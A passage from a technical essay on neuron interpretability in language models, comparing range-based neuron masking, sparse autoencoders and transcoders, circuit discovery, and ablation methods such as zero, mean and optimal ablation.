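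Haider and colleagues also tried replacing each selected neuron's activation with its average on Wikipedia text. On DBpedia, this raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8, compared with about 5.2 for full masking with zeros. The resting-value model doesn't predict this, since the average is closer to a neuron's usual activations than zero is, at least in squared distance. The result covers only residual coordinates in one layer of one model, so I wouldn't generalize from it, but it is a reason not to assume that a more typical constant always raises perplexity less.

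Their best replacement scaled the activation instead of setting it to a constant. Within the target range, it multiplied the activation by a factor that rose from 0 at the centre of the range to 0.5 at the edges. This raised perplexity by only 0.4 to 0.6. For one DBpedia class, accuracy on other classes fell by 0.215, compared with 0.551 when they replaced every activation in the range with the neuron's average.

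### How well do the ranges separate concepts?

The detailed results in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* show more overlap between concepts than its abstract, which describes the overlap as minimal. For Llama on AG-News, two classes overlapped by less than 25 percent in only 18 percent of comparisons, and by more than 75 percent in 28 percent. On a dataset of emotions, 42 percent of comparisons showed more than 75 percent overlap. Separation was better in BERT, where about half of the AG-News comparisons had less than 25 percent overlap. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that overlap prevents their method from fully separating the concepts in a neuron.

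*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measures this more directly. It gives each neuron a score that is 0 if its activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. The average for Gemma 2 2B was between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets, including 0.366 on AG-News. The score is the square root of a ratio, so it is easier to interpret when squared. If AG-News's four classes are equally common, a neuron with a score of 0.366 provides about 13 percent of the information needed to identify an article's class.

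Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that an intervention shouldn't treat all activations within a range alike. Their method estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and shrinks the activation by that proportion. If an activation of 1.2 is three times as likely under sports as under all the other classes combined, the probability that it came from sports is 0.75, so the method reduces the activation to 0.3. This method raised perplexity least of those they compared.

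Haider and colleagues also took individual texts from the bottom, middle and top of a neuron's range and had a language model identify what each group had in common. Among science and technology texts, the bottom of neuron 1525's range included an article about genetically altered "marathon racers", the middle contained articles about computer chips, and the top included articles about subscription plans and the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They interpret this as a gradual shift from one concept to another. However, the language model had the class labels and the part of the range each group came from, which may have biased it toward finding such a pattern.

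The kind of neuron also limits what these results show. A "neuron" in NeuronLens is a coordinate of the residual stream after the next-to-last layer, recorded in Llama and GPT-2 at the position where the model is about to name the class. By that point the stream has to contain the model's answer. A range for sports may therefore partly correspond to "the next word is *Sports*" and might not apply when the model reads about a football match in other text. In GPT-2, the distributions for different classes overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6. However, Haider and colleagues found similar advantages for range masking with finer concepts from Wikipedia text, such as pronouns and closing punctuation, so the method isn't limited to classification labels.

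In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis, so a concept's ranges depend on the choice of coordinates, as the peaks of attention neurons do. Rotating the coordinates, as the compression method *QuaRot* (2024) does, would change those ranges, and two concepts with separate ranges on one coordinate could overlap on every new one.

### Bell curves and heavy tails

NeuronLens assumes that a neuron's activations on one concept are roughly Gaussian. To check this, Haider and colleagues calculated kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and a Laplace distribution has a kurtosis of 6. The average over Llama's neurons was between 3.2 and 4.0, depending on the dataset.

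They also ran a test that counts a neuron as practically normal if its cumulative distribution never differs from a Gaussian's by more than 0.1. Between 91 and nearly 100 percent of neurons passed. But this test is too lenient to rule out heavy tails, because a Laplace distribution would also pass. Its cumulative distribution differs from that of a Gaussian with the same mean and variance by at most about 0.06. The kurtosis figures are better evidence, though they are averages, so some neurons could be exceptions.

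*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes a different distribution of activations for gated MLP neurons, sharply peaked at zero with heavy tails on both sides. In the paper's histogram of one neuron in Gemma 3 4B, a mixture of Laplace distributions fits the activations better than a Gaussian does. Large positive and large negative activations were about equally common in that neuron, and most of them occurred when the gate reading was positive.

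The kind of neuron is one likely reason for the difference. A residual coordinate is a sum of contributions from many components, and sums of many small, fairly independent terms tend towards a Gaussian. A gated neuron's activation is roughly a product of two linear functions of the residual stream, and products have heavier tails. If the two were independent Gaussians with a mean of zero, their product would have a kurtosis of 9. If the gate also set negative values to zero, as a ReLU does, the kurtosis would be 18. So a gated neuron could have a sharp peak and heavy tails without detecting anything in particular.

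The other possible reason is that Haider and colleagues looked at one concept at a time. Suppose that a neuron's activations are Gaussian with a mean of 6 on the 5 percent of texts that contain some concept, and Gaussian with a mean of 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The activations on all the texts together have a kurtosis of about 9, because the texts with the concept form a long tail. Separating the activations by concept would give two Gaussian distributions, each with a kurtosis of 3.

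There is good evidence that the distribution of activations depends on the kind of neuron. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) recorded several kinds of activation in Llama 3 8B on the same web text, without sorting it by concept. The vectors that enter the attention and MLP layers, which are rescaled copies of the residual stream, had roughly Gaussian distributions. The values inside those layers, which include attention neurons and gated MLP neurons, had roughly Laplace distributions. All were centred at zero with a single peak. Sorting by concept can't explain this contrast, but it may contribute to the difference between NeuronLens and the MLP results. Comparing the same gated neurons with and without sorting the texts by concept could test this.

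Training can affect the distributions too. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compares two otherwise identical 12-million-parameter models, one trained with Adam and the other with stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 in the Adam model and stayed near 0 in the other. The high kurtosis reflects the outlier coordinates that Elhage and colleagues studied, not the shape of each coordinate's own distribution, but it suggests that an average can look ordinary even when some coordinates have very unusual values.

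### Are small activations close enough to rest to ignore?

The resting-value model is most convincing for ReLU neurons. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues note that about 95 percent of hidden activations in the MLP layers of ReLU transformers are zero. Zero is these neurons' most common value, and at zero a neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. A gated neuron's activation is seldom exactly zero, so whether it has a resting state depends on whether the small activations around the peak of its distribution matter.

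Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues tested this while trying to make models run faster. They set small activations throughout the model to zero, choosing which ones separately for each token. The perplexity of Llama 3 8B rose from 5.87 to 5.94 with 25 percent of activations set to zero, 6.67 with 50 percent and 9.06 with 65 percent.

In Mistral 7B, zeroing the smaller half of the activations raised perplexity from 4.92 to 5.31, a rise in loss of about 0.08. When Pochinkov and colleagues zeroed a random half of Mistral's attention neurons on every token, the loss rose by 0.60, from 1.89 to 2.49. The two experiments used different texts and different sets of activations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the damage from zero ablation comes from the tokens on which a neuron is far from zero.

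This fits the resting-value model, but it would also be true of almost any distribution centred at zero. The half of the values closest to zero accounts for only about 7 percent of the total squared activation in a Gaussian distribution, and about 3 percent in a Laplace distribution, so setting those values to zero changes little, whether or not they represent the absence of a feature.

Small activations can also matter without showing up in an average over a whole text. For example, the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "again" with small activations, but setting them to zero would hardly affect perplexity, because the word is a small part of any text.

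## Are neurons or learned directions the better unit of analysis?

The interpretations so far treat a neuron's activation as one quantity with a meaning of its own. If a layer is in superposition, with more features than neurons, the activation is a mixture, and the meaningful units are directions that run across many neurons. A layer's vector of activations, x, is then approximately

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

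Here dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, fᵢ is the feature's strength on the current input (zero for most features), and b is a constant vector. A neuron's activation is one coordinate of this sum. Suppose three features are present at strengths 4, 2 and 1, and their directions have entries of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 for some neuron. If the neuron's entry in b is zero, its activation is 2 + 0.6 − 0.4, or 2.2. Other combinations would give the same value, as in the earlier example with three features.

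### How researchers learn the directions

Nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers train a second, smaller network to find them. In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder computes the feature strengths from the activations, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the strengths:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder vectors eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the biases to minimise

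|x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Some features stopped activating during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

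A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but its encoder takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and its decoder predicts the layer's output. Each transcoder feature therefore reads from one direction and writes to another, like a neuron, and the whole transcoder can replace the layer. Two common designs limit the number of active features more directly than a penalty on their strengths does. TopK keeps only the *k* strongest features at each token, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

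All these dictionaries leave some error. In the earlier example of three features on two coordinates, an encoder could compute dot products with the three directions. When features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, the activations are (0.5, 0.866), and this encoder gives each of those two features a strength of 0.5. The reconstruction is (0.25, 0.433), half of the original vector. The sparsity penalty causes a further error even when only one feature is present. If its true strength is 1, the training loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest when the estimated strength *f* is 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate would be 0.9.

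To measure how much the reconstruction error matters, Bricken and colleagues ran the transformer with the reconstructed activations in place of the real ones. The 4,096 features preserved 79 percent of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provides, and one of the largest dictionaries preserved 94.5 percent. The baseline for these percentages is zero ablation of the whole layer. A less harmful replacement value would have made the layer's contribution look smaller, so the same reconstruction error would have been a larger share of it.

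### The 2023 case for directions

One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which its strength was above 5. No neuron resembled it. Bricken and colleagues searched every neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic and found a single passage. The feature's direction had entries with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A dictionary trained on a second transformer, which differed only in its random seed, contained a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

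They had chosen this feature because Arabic script is easy to identify automatically, so they also compared features and neurons more broadly. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from 11 evenly spaced intervals between zero and each unit's maximum activation, to avoid the problems with looking only at top activations. He took into account how specific an explanation was and whether it fitted both the activations and the tokens that the unit promotes. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. Anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable, while 0 meant that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis.

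Claude also did better with features than with neurons. Given an explanation of a feature, it could tell the tokens the feature promotes from random ones 74 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for neurons and 50 percent for guessing. This result is useful because the dictionary learned only from activations, with no information about their effect on the output. The control for the activations was less clear, because a dictionary trained on a transformer with shuffled weights also contained many features for single tokens. Some easily interpreted features can therefore come from the text alone, although Bricken and colleagues could make little sense of the other features in that dictionary.

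"Towards Monosemanticity" uses a toy case to explain why an earlier attempt to build a model with interpretable neurons was abandoned. Suppose that four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each determine the next token. The model has one neuron, which is on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly on A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, even though a single on-or-off neuron leaves no room for superposition.

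This is good evidence that directions were the better unit in that transformer. But it had only 512 neurons to do all the MLP computation for modeling general text, while Llama 3.1 8B has about 900 times as many.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a part of a model that accounts for its behaviour on a task. If neurons are a poor unit, a circuit of neurons should need many more parts than a circuit of learned features. Arora and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama 3.1 8B, using their verb-agreement pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They measured m, the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

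To find the important neurons without ablating each one, they estimated every neuron's effect as

attribution = (a − a′) × (change in m per unit of activation)

where a is the neuron's activation on the original sentence and a′ its activation on the paired sentence, here "The parent". For the hypothetical neuron in the earlier table, this gives (3 − (−1)) × 0.5 = 2, which matches the effect of patching. In a real model the second factor changes as the activation changes. A common method, integrated gradients, averages it over several points between a′ and a, but this is slow and often noisy in deep models.

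Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which treats the model as linear around the current input. It keeps the attention weights, the factor that rescales the residual stream, and the sigmoid factor in SiLU fixed. Where the model multiplies two quantities, as a gated neuron does, each gets half the credit for the product. Arora and colleagues used this simplified model only to rank neurons, then tested the selected circuits in the original model.

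The tests use mean ablation. With m(circuit) for the score when everything outside the circuit is ablated, m(rest) for the score when the circuit itself is ablated, m(none) for the score when all the candidate neurons are ablated, and m(model) for the intact model,

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does the whole task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do any of the task without it. The name "completeness" is confusing, since a lower number means a more complete circuit. Suppose m is 4.5 in the intact model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If m is 4.1 with everything but the circuit ablated, and 0.9 with only the circuit ablated, then the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.1.

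Earlier comparisons that found neurons far inferior to learned features treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, circuits became about 100 times smaller, which they attribute to the privileged basis of the hidden activations. Smaller circuits are also to be expected because a neuron's write vector in this model has 4,096 entries, so capturing one neuron's contribution in output coordinates can take thousands of them.

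With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. This matched the results for sparse autoencoders, although the autoencoder circuits had the advantage of being able to include the reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret.

A small circuit could still consist of neurons that people can't interpret. Arora and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons for this question. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The 23 neurons therefore have roles that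 people can understand, but because they were picked for their meaningful descriptions, it is unclear how many of the other 234 do.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

If neurons work this well, transcoders may already be recovering them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron. Because a gated neuron computes roughly a product, they compared each feature's encoder with the sum and the difference of the neuron's two read vectors, one for each sign of the neuron's activation. A feature counted as a match if both its encoder and decoder had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the same neuron.

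In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, features that matched a neuron made up 4 to 31 percent of the dictionary in the second half of the layers, but 14 to 59 percent of the features active on a typical token. Their share of active features was above half in seven of the 13 transcoders, and was usually lower in the first half of the layers. The matching features are rarely exact copies of their neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical matching feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

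Shabalin and Piotrowski next tested which features a transcoder finds reliably. They trained pairs of transcoders on that layer, identical except for the random seed, and called a feature stable if it had a close match in the other transcoder. About 20,000 of the roughly 260,000 features in a TopK transcoder were stable. Of these, 12,600 matched a neuron, although features that matched a neuron made up only about 5 percent of all features. Most of the remaining features differed between runs, and many had stayed close to their random starting directions.

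This supports the paper's view that neurons are the main stable features transcoders learn, but only for TopK transcoders. A JumpReLU transcoder of the same size had 67,000 stable features, of which at most 13,000 matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the other features, at least 54,000, that recurred across seeds. This exception matters because most of the 13 public transcoders use JumpReLU.

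Learned directions can also depend on where training starts. A transcoder whose encoders started out pointing along neurons reached the same loss as one whose encoders started in random directions, but 92 percent of its features had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11 percent for the random start. Because two very different dictionaries fit the layer equally well, a good fit can't show that the model uses the directions in either one.

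### Accurate activations and accurate behaviour

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how well neurons and transcoders can replace an MLP layer. They kept only the most active neurons at each token and set the rest to zero. This alone worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the error in the layer's output was larger than the variation in the output itself. They then trained a linear map to correct the output. With this correction, the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, even though the transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately.

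They conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but doesn't matter to the model's behaviour. The comparison favours neurons, though, because the linear map was trained directly to keep predictions close to the original model's. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same extra training. The best Gemma transcoders did better than neurons on a different measure, which is how much of a prediction can be traced through a graph of active units.

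A separate analysis, which needs no such correction, compares how a layer's output and the transcoder's output would respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a full transcoder scored about 0.3. Using only the features that match neurons gave about the same score, while using only the remaining features gave about 0.05.

### Where learned directions do better

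In a sorting test, a language model saw ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then had to decide which unit an additional passage belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used each unit's strongest passages. When the passages came from across the activation range, scores fell noticeably more for neurons than for transcoder features. This agrees with the 2023 ratings, which also covered the whole range, and it means the case for neurons holds only for their strong activations.

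Transcoders also have a clear advantage with very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and looked for the single neuron or feature in the first six layers that best detected each one. They ran a similar comparison on 113 broader tasks, such as recognising sentiment or computer code. The scores below are for Gemma 3 4B, and an AUC of 0.5 is again no better than chance:

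| Test | Neurons | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Broad tasks, best single unit (AUC) | 0.877 | 0.849 |
| Word pairs, best single unit in the first layer (AUC) | 0.891 | 0.988 |
| Chosen unit's top passage contains the word pair | 0.0% | 75.6% |

The last row shows the difference best. A neuron can distinguish "social security" from similar phrases fairly well in a prepared test, yet respond most strongly to something else. The transcoder usually has a feature for the phrase itself. But this advantage depends on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the rate was 21.7 percent for a transcoder trained with a special objective and 2.6 percent for an ordinary TopK transcoder.

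Some features that combine a few neurons are more specific than the individual neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, but none is specific to the colour. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons are specific to red.

### Already clean?

The most ambitious case for neurons is Nick Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped start the 2023 OpenAI project that found few interpretable neurons in GPT-2, and now argues that the field misread its early evidence.

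InceptionV1 is the image model with the well-known neuron for cat faces and cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of unrelated ones. If superposition were the reason neurons are hard to interpret, a smaller network should have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

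Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role grows by small steps. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron could mistake it for an arbitrary mixture.

For language models, the essay estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. About 7 percent more have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Removing a group of 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", as Yavuz recounts in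 *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026).

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, measured some of this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen MLPs raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is an easy standard. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

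Other models need more of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons on each token, compared with 21.5 percent for the largest. The share falls with size, but the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a full explanation of one of its predictions is longer.

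Neurons look simpler when judged by what they add to the residual stream than when judged by their inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a password-cracking program and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes "John". They estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

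Given the 2026 findings, single neurons are a reasonable first choice for analyzing strong activations in the later layers of large models. Learned directions are still better supported for early layers, moderate activations and concepts as narrow as one phrase.

### Regions of the input space

*Polytope Lens* (Black et al., 2022) proposes regions of the input space as a third kind of unit. A ReLU neuron is either off or a linear function of its input. Each pattern of on and off neurons in a ReLU network corresponds to a region with flat boundaries, called a polytope. The same neurons are on throughout a polytope, so the network is linear there, apart from a constant.

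A network with one input, x, and two neurons shows the idea:

output = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1)

Below 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the output is x. Above 1, both are on and the output is 2 − x. Increasing x raises the output in the second region and lowers it in the third, so the direction "more x" has no single effect. This could explain why scaling up activations without changing their direction changed the output from "cougar" to "fire screen" in the experiment Chan cited.

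Dividing inputs into regions by which neurons are on or off gives an exact account of ReLU networks, but the account is hard to use. A layer with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so researchers have to group regions before they can interpret them, which means deciding which regions are similar. In current language models, SiLU and the softmax in attention also make the boundaries between regions less sharp.

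### What an ablation removes

If neurons are the right unit of analysis, zeroing a neuron removes one feature, or two if its positive and negative activations have different meanings. To study just one of the two, an experimenter can zero the neuron only when its activation has the matching sign.

If the units are directions, zeroing a neuron removes part of every feature whose direction includes it. Zeroing the neuron that correlated most with the Arabic feature would disrupt the processing of several languages and leave most of the Arabic feature in place, because the feature's direction extends over many other neurons. Bricken and colleagues ablated the feature itself by calculating its strength, subtracting that multiple of its direction from all the neurons' activations, and running the rest of the model. In one passage, this made every token in Arabic script harder to predict and the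 full stop easier to predict.

Ablating a feature removes only what the dictionary attributes to it. The Arabic feature was often inactive on the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature was active, so subtracting the first would change nothing there. The encoder can also assign a feature the wrong strength. In the example with three features on two coordinates, it assigns feature 2 half strength when features 1 and 2 are both fully present. Subtracting that half leaves (0.75, 0.433), while removing the whole feature would leave (1, 0). Half of feature 2 remains, even though the encoder now assigns it a strength of zero.

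When a transcoder feature closely matches a neuron, ablating either one should have similar effects on the inputs where both are active. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski ablated the contributions of features that matched a known set of arithmetic neurons, and addition accuracy fell from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. But matching features tend to be active less often than their neurons, so zeroing the neuron will usually affect more text.

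If the units are regions, zeroing a neuron removes a boundary. Zeroing the second neuron in the small network above makes the output x for every positive input, so the second and third regions merge. The output at x = 2 rises from 0 to 2, but nothing changes at x = 0.8 because the neuron was already off there.

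## How much does the replacement value change an ablation result?

For the hypothetical neuron that promotes "are", the measured effect of ablation ranged from half a unit to two units, depending only on the replacement value. Choosing between these results requires deciding what an ablation should estimate. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose comparing the intact model's performance on a task with the best performance it could reach without a given component, which can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

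This definition puts three conditions on the experiment. The experimenter changes only the component's value. The new value contains no information about the current input. Among the values that meet the first two conditions, the experimenter uses the one that reduces the model's performance least.

Li and Janson measure harm by the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the ablated model's. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Li and Janson prefer this measure to comparing predictions with the correct answers, partly because removing a component can make a model better at a narrow task even though the component may be part of how the model normally does it.

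### Deletion and spoofing

Ablation can do two kinds of harm in the resting-value model. Deletion removes information, and spoofing inserts false information through the replacement value. That value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with information from other components, which can produce abnormal activations in later layers.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and two labels, and relies entirely on one component to distinguish the inputs. If the component's information is removed, the reasonable prediction is 50 percent for each label, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead substitutes the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 100 percent, and the loss is infinite. Even at 99 percent, the loss would be 4.6. The original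 information is missing in every case, so any loss above 0.69 comes from spoofing.

The spoofed value in this example is normal for the component, so keeping activations within their usual range doesn't prevent spoofing. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer nearly determine any one neuron's value, so almost any replacement creates a combination that is new to the model. A new combination doesn't cause spoofing if later layers respond to the old and new values in the same way.

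### Total and partial ablation

An ablation is total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it may depend on the input. Zero, mean and peak ablation are total because they use a constant. Resample ablation with a randomly drawn input is also total, even though the value changes from run to run.

Adding random noise to an activation is a partial ablation, because the noisy value still reflects the original one. Patching is also partial, because the two inputs usually have something in common. "The parent" and "The parents" differ only in number, so a neuron's value on one phrase still contains information about the noun they share. Patching between them tests whether the neuron matters for number but preserves its other contributions.

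### The constant that does the least harm

Optimal ablation fixes a component, such as a neuron, at the constant that gives the lowest average loss on the task. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation of that component can give a lower average loss.

The proof is short. Any total ablation draws its replacement value, A, without regard to the input. Whenever A happens to equal some number a, the inputs are still a fair sample of the task, so the average loss in those cases is g(a). The overall loss is therefore an average of g over the values drawn, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value it includes:

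loss = average of g(A) ≥ g(a*)

The argument fails for partial ablation because the inputs that receive a particular value are not a fair sample. In the extreme case, an experimenter could replace each activation with itself and measure no effect.

Every total ablation deletes the same information, so any loss beyond g(a*) under another method must come from spoofing. The optimal loss, g(a*), may also include some spoofing. For example, a neuron whose activation is always close to +3 or −3 may have no value that is neutral for later layers, in which case even the best constant distorts their computation a little.

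No formula gives the best constant for a real model. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same, with up to 1,000 training steps. Zero ablation needs no preparation, which helps explain why it remains common.

### When the mean is best, and when it isn't

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on 90 percent of inputs and 10 on the other 10 percent, and that the harm from ablating it equals the squared error in its activation. Mean ablation sets the activation to 1, which is off by 1 on 90 percent of inputs and by 9 on the rest, so the average harm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81, or 9. Zero ablation is off by 10 on 10 percent of inputs, so its average harm is 10. Resampling is off by 10 when the drawn value differs from the original, which happens 18 percent of the time, so its average harm is 18.

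For any constant c,

average squared error = variance + (mean − c)²

This neuron's activations have a variance of 9, so the average squared change in activation is 9 under mean ablation. Zero ablation adds the squared distance from 0 to the mean, which is 1, for a total of 10. Resampling draws the replacement value c at random from the neuron's activations, so the squared distance from c to the mean also averages 9, and the total is 18, exactly twice the total for mean ablation. It was also twice as large for the neuron with two peaks.

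Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement if the model's output depends linearly on the component and harm is measured by squared error in the output. Using an approximation of the loss, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that the mean is also the best constant for attention heads if the loss is equally curved on all inputs and its slopes cancel out across them.

A nonlinear model need not meet these conditions. Suppose that a later component's response rises by 20 for every unit of the neuron's activation until it reaches 10, and then stays at 10. Without ablation, the response is 0 when the neuron is at 0, and 10 when it is at 10. Now let the harm be the squared error in this response:

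| Value written in | Cost if harm is the squared error in the activation | Cost if harm is the squared error in the later response |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 10 |
| Mean (1) | 9 | 90 |
| Resample | 18 | 18 |
| Best constant | 9 (at 1) | 9 (at 0.05) |

Mean ablation, previously the best method, is now by far the worst. An activation of 1 is enough to produce the full response of 10, so mean ablation makes the later component respond on every input as if the neuron were at 10. Spoofing accounts for 81 of the 90 units of harm. The best constant, 0.05, produces a response of 1, a compromise between the two real responses.

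### Results in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name, here "John". They ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small one at a time. For counterfactual ablation, a form of patching, they took the component's value from the same sentence with the names replaced by random ones.

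| | Zero | Resample | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss across components | 0.0584 | 0.0559 | 0.0405 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | 11.1% | 17.7% | 33.0% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.828 | 0.825 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, a better choice of constant would remove about two thirds of the loss from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the loss from zero ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the loss measured by these older methods was therefore due to spoofing. The average loss from resampling was about 1.4 times that from mean ablation, rather than the factor of two that squared error would predict, so squared error only roughly predicts harm in this model.

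The loss from counterfactual ablation is close to the optimal loss for the median component but more than eight times as high on average. For a minority of components, substituting values from another sentence must therefore raise the loss far more than substituting a good constant.

These percentages are for heads and MLP blocks, and may not carry over to single neurons. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 coordinates, and Li and Janson fitted separate constants for different token positions, so they had many numbers to adjust. A single neuron has only one number per position, which leaves much less room to improve on the mean.

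Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to test circuits, by ablating every connection outside the circuit. They compared a circuit other researchers had worked out by hand for this task with circuits found by automatic search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29 percent lower than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, searches found circuits smaller than the hand-built one with losses 84 to 85 percent lower. Li and Janson think the hand-built circuit contains roughly the right parts, and conclude that spoofing had made it look worse than it is.

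The gap might also be narrower because fitted constants partly make up for whatever a circuit lacks, which would make a mediocre circuit look better. Li and Janson acknowledge the related risk that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely in complex tasks, because keeping many such mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

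### What zero removes and the mean keeps

Zero ablation and mean ablation also differ in what they remove. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference dataset and the current input's departure from that average. For a neuron, this would be

a = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both the mean activation and the deviation from it, δ(x), while mean ablation removes only δ(x). García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use this difference to make models smaller. They make a zero ablation permanent by deleting the component, and a mean ablation permanent by replacing the component with a fixed vector added on every input.

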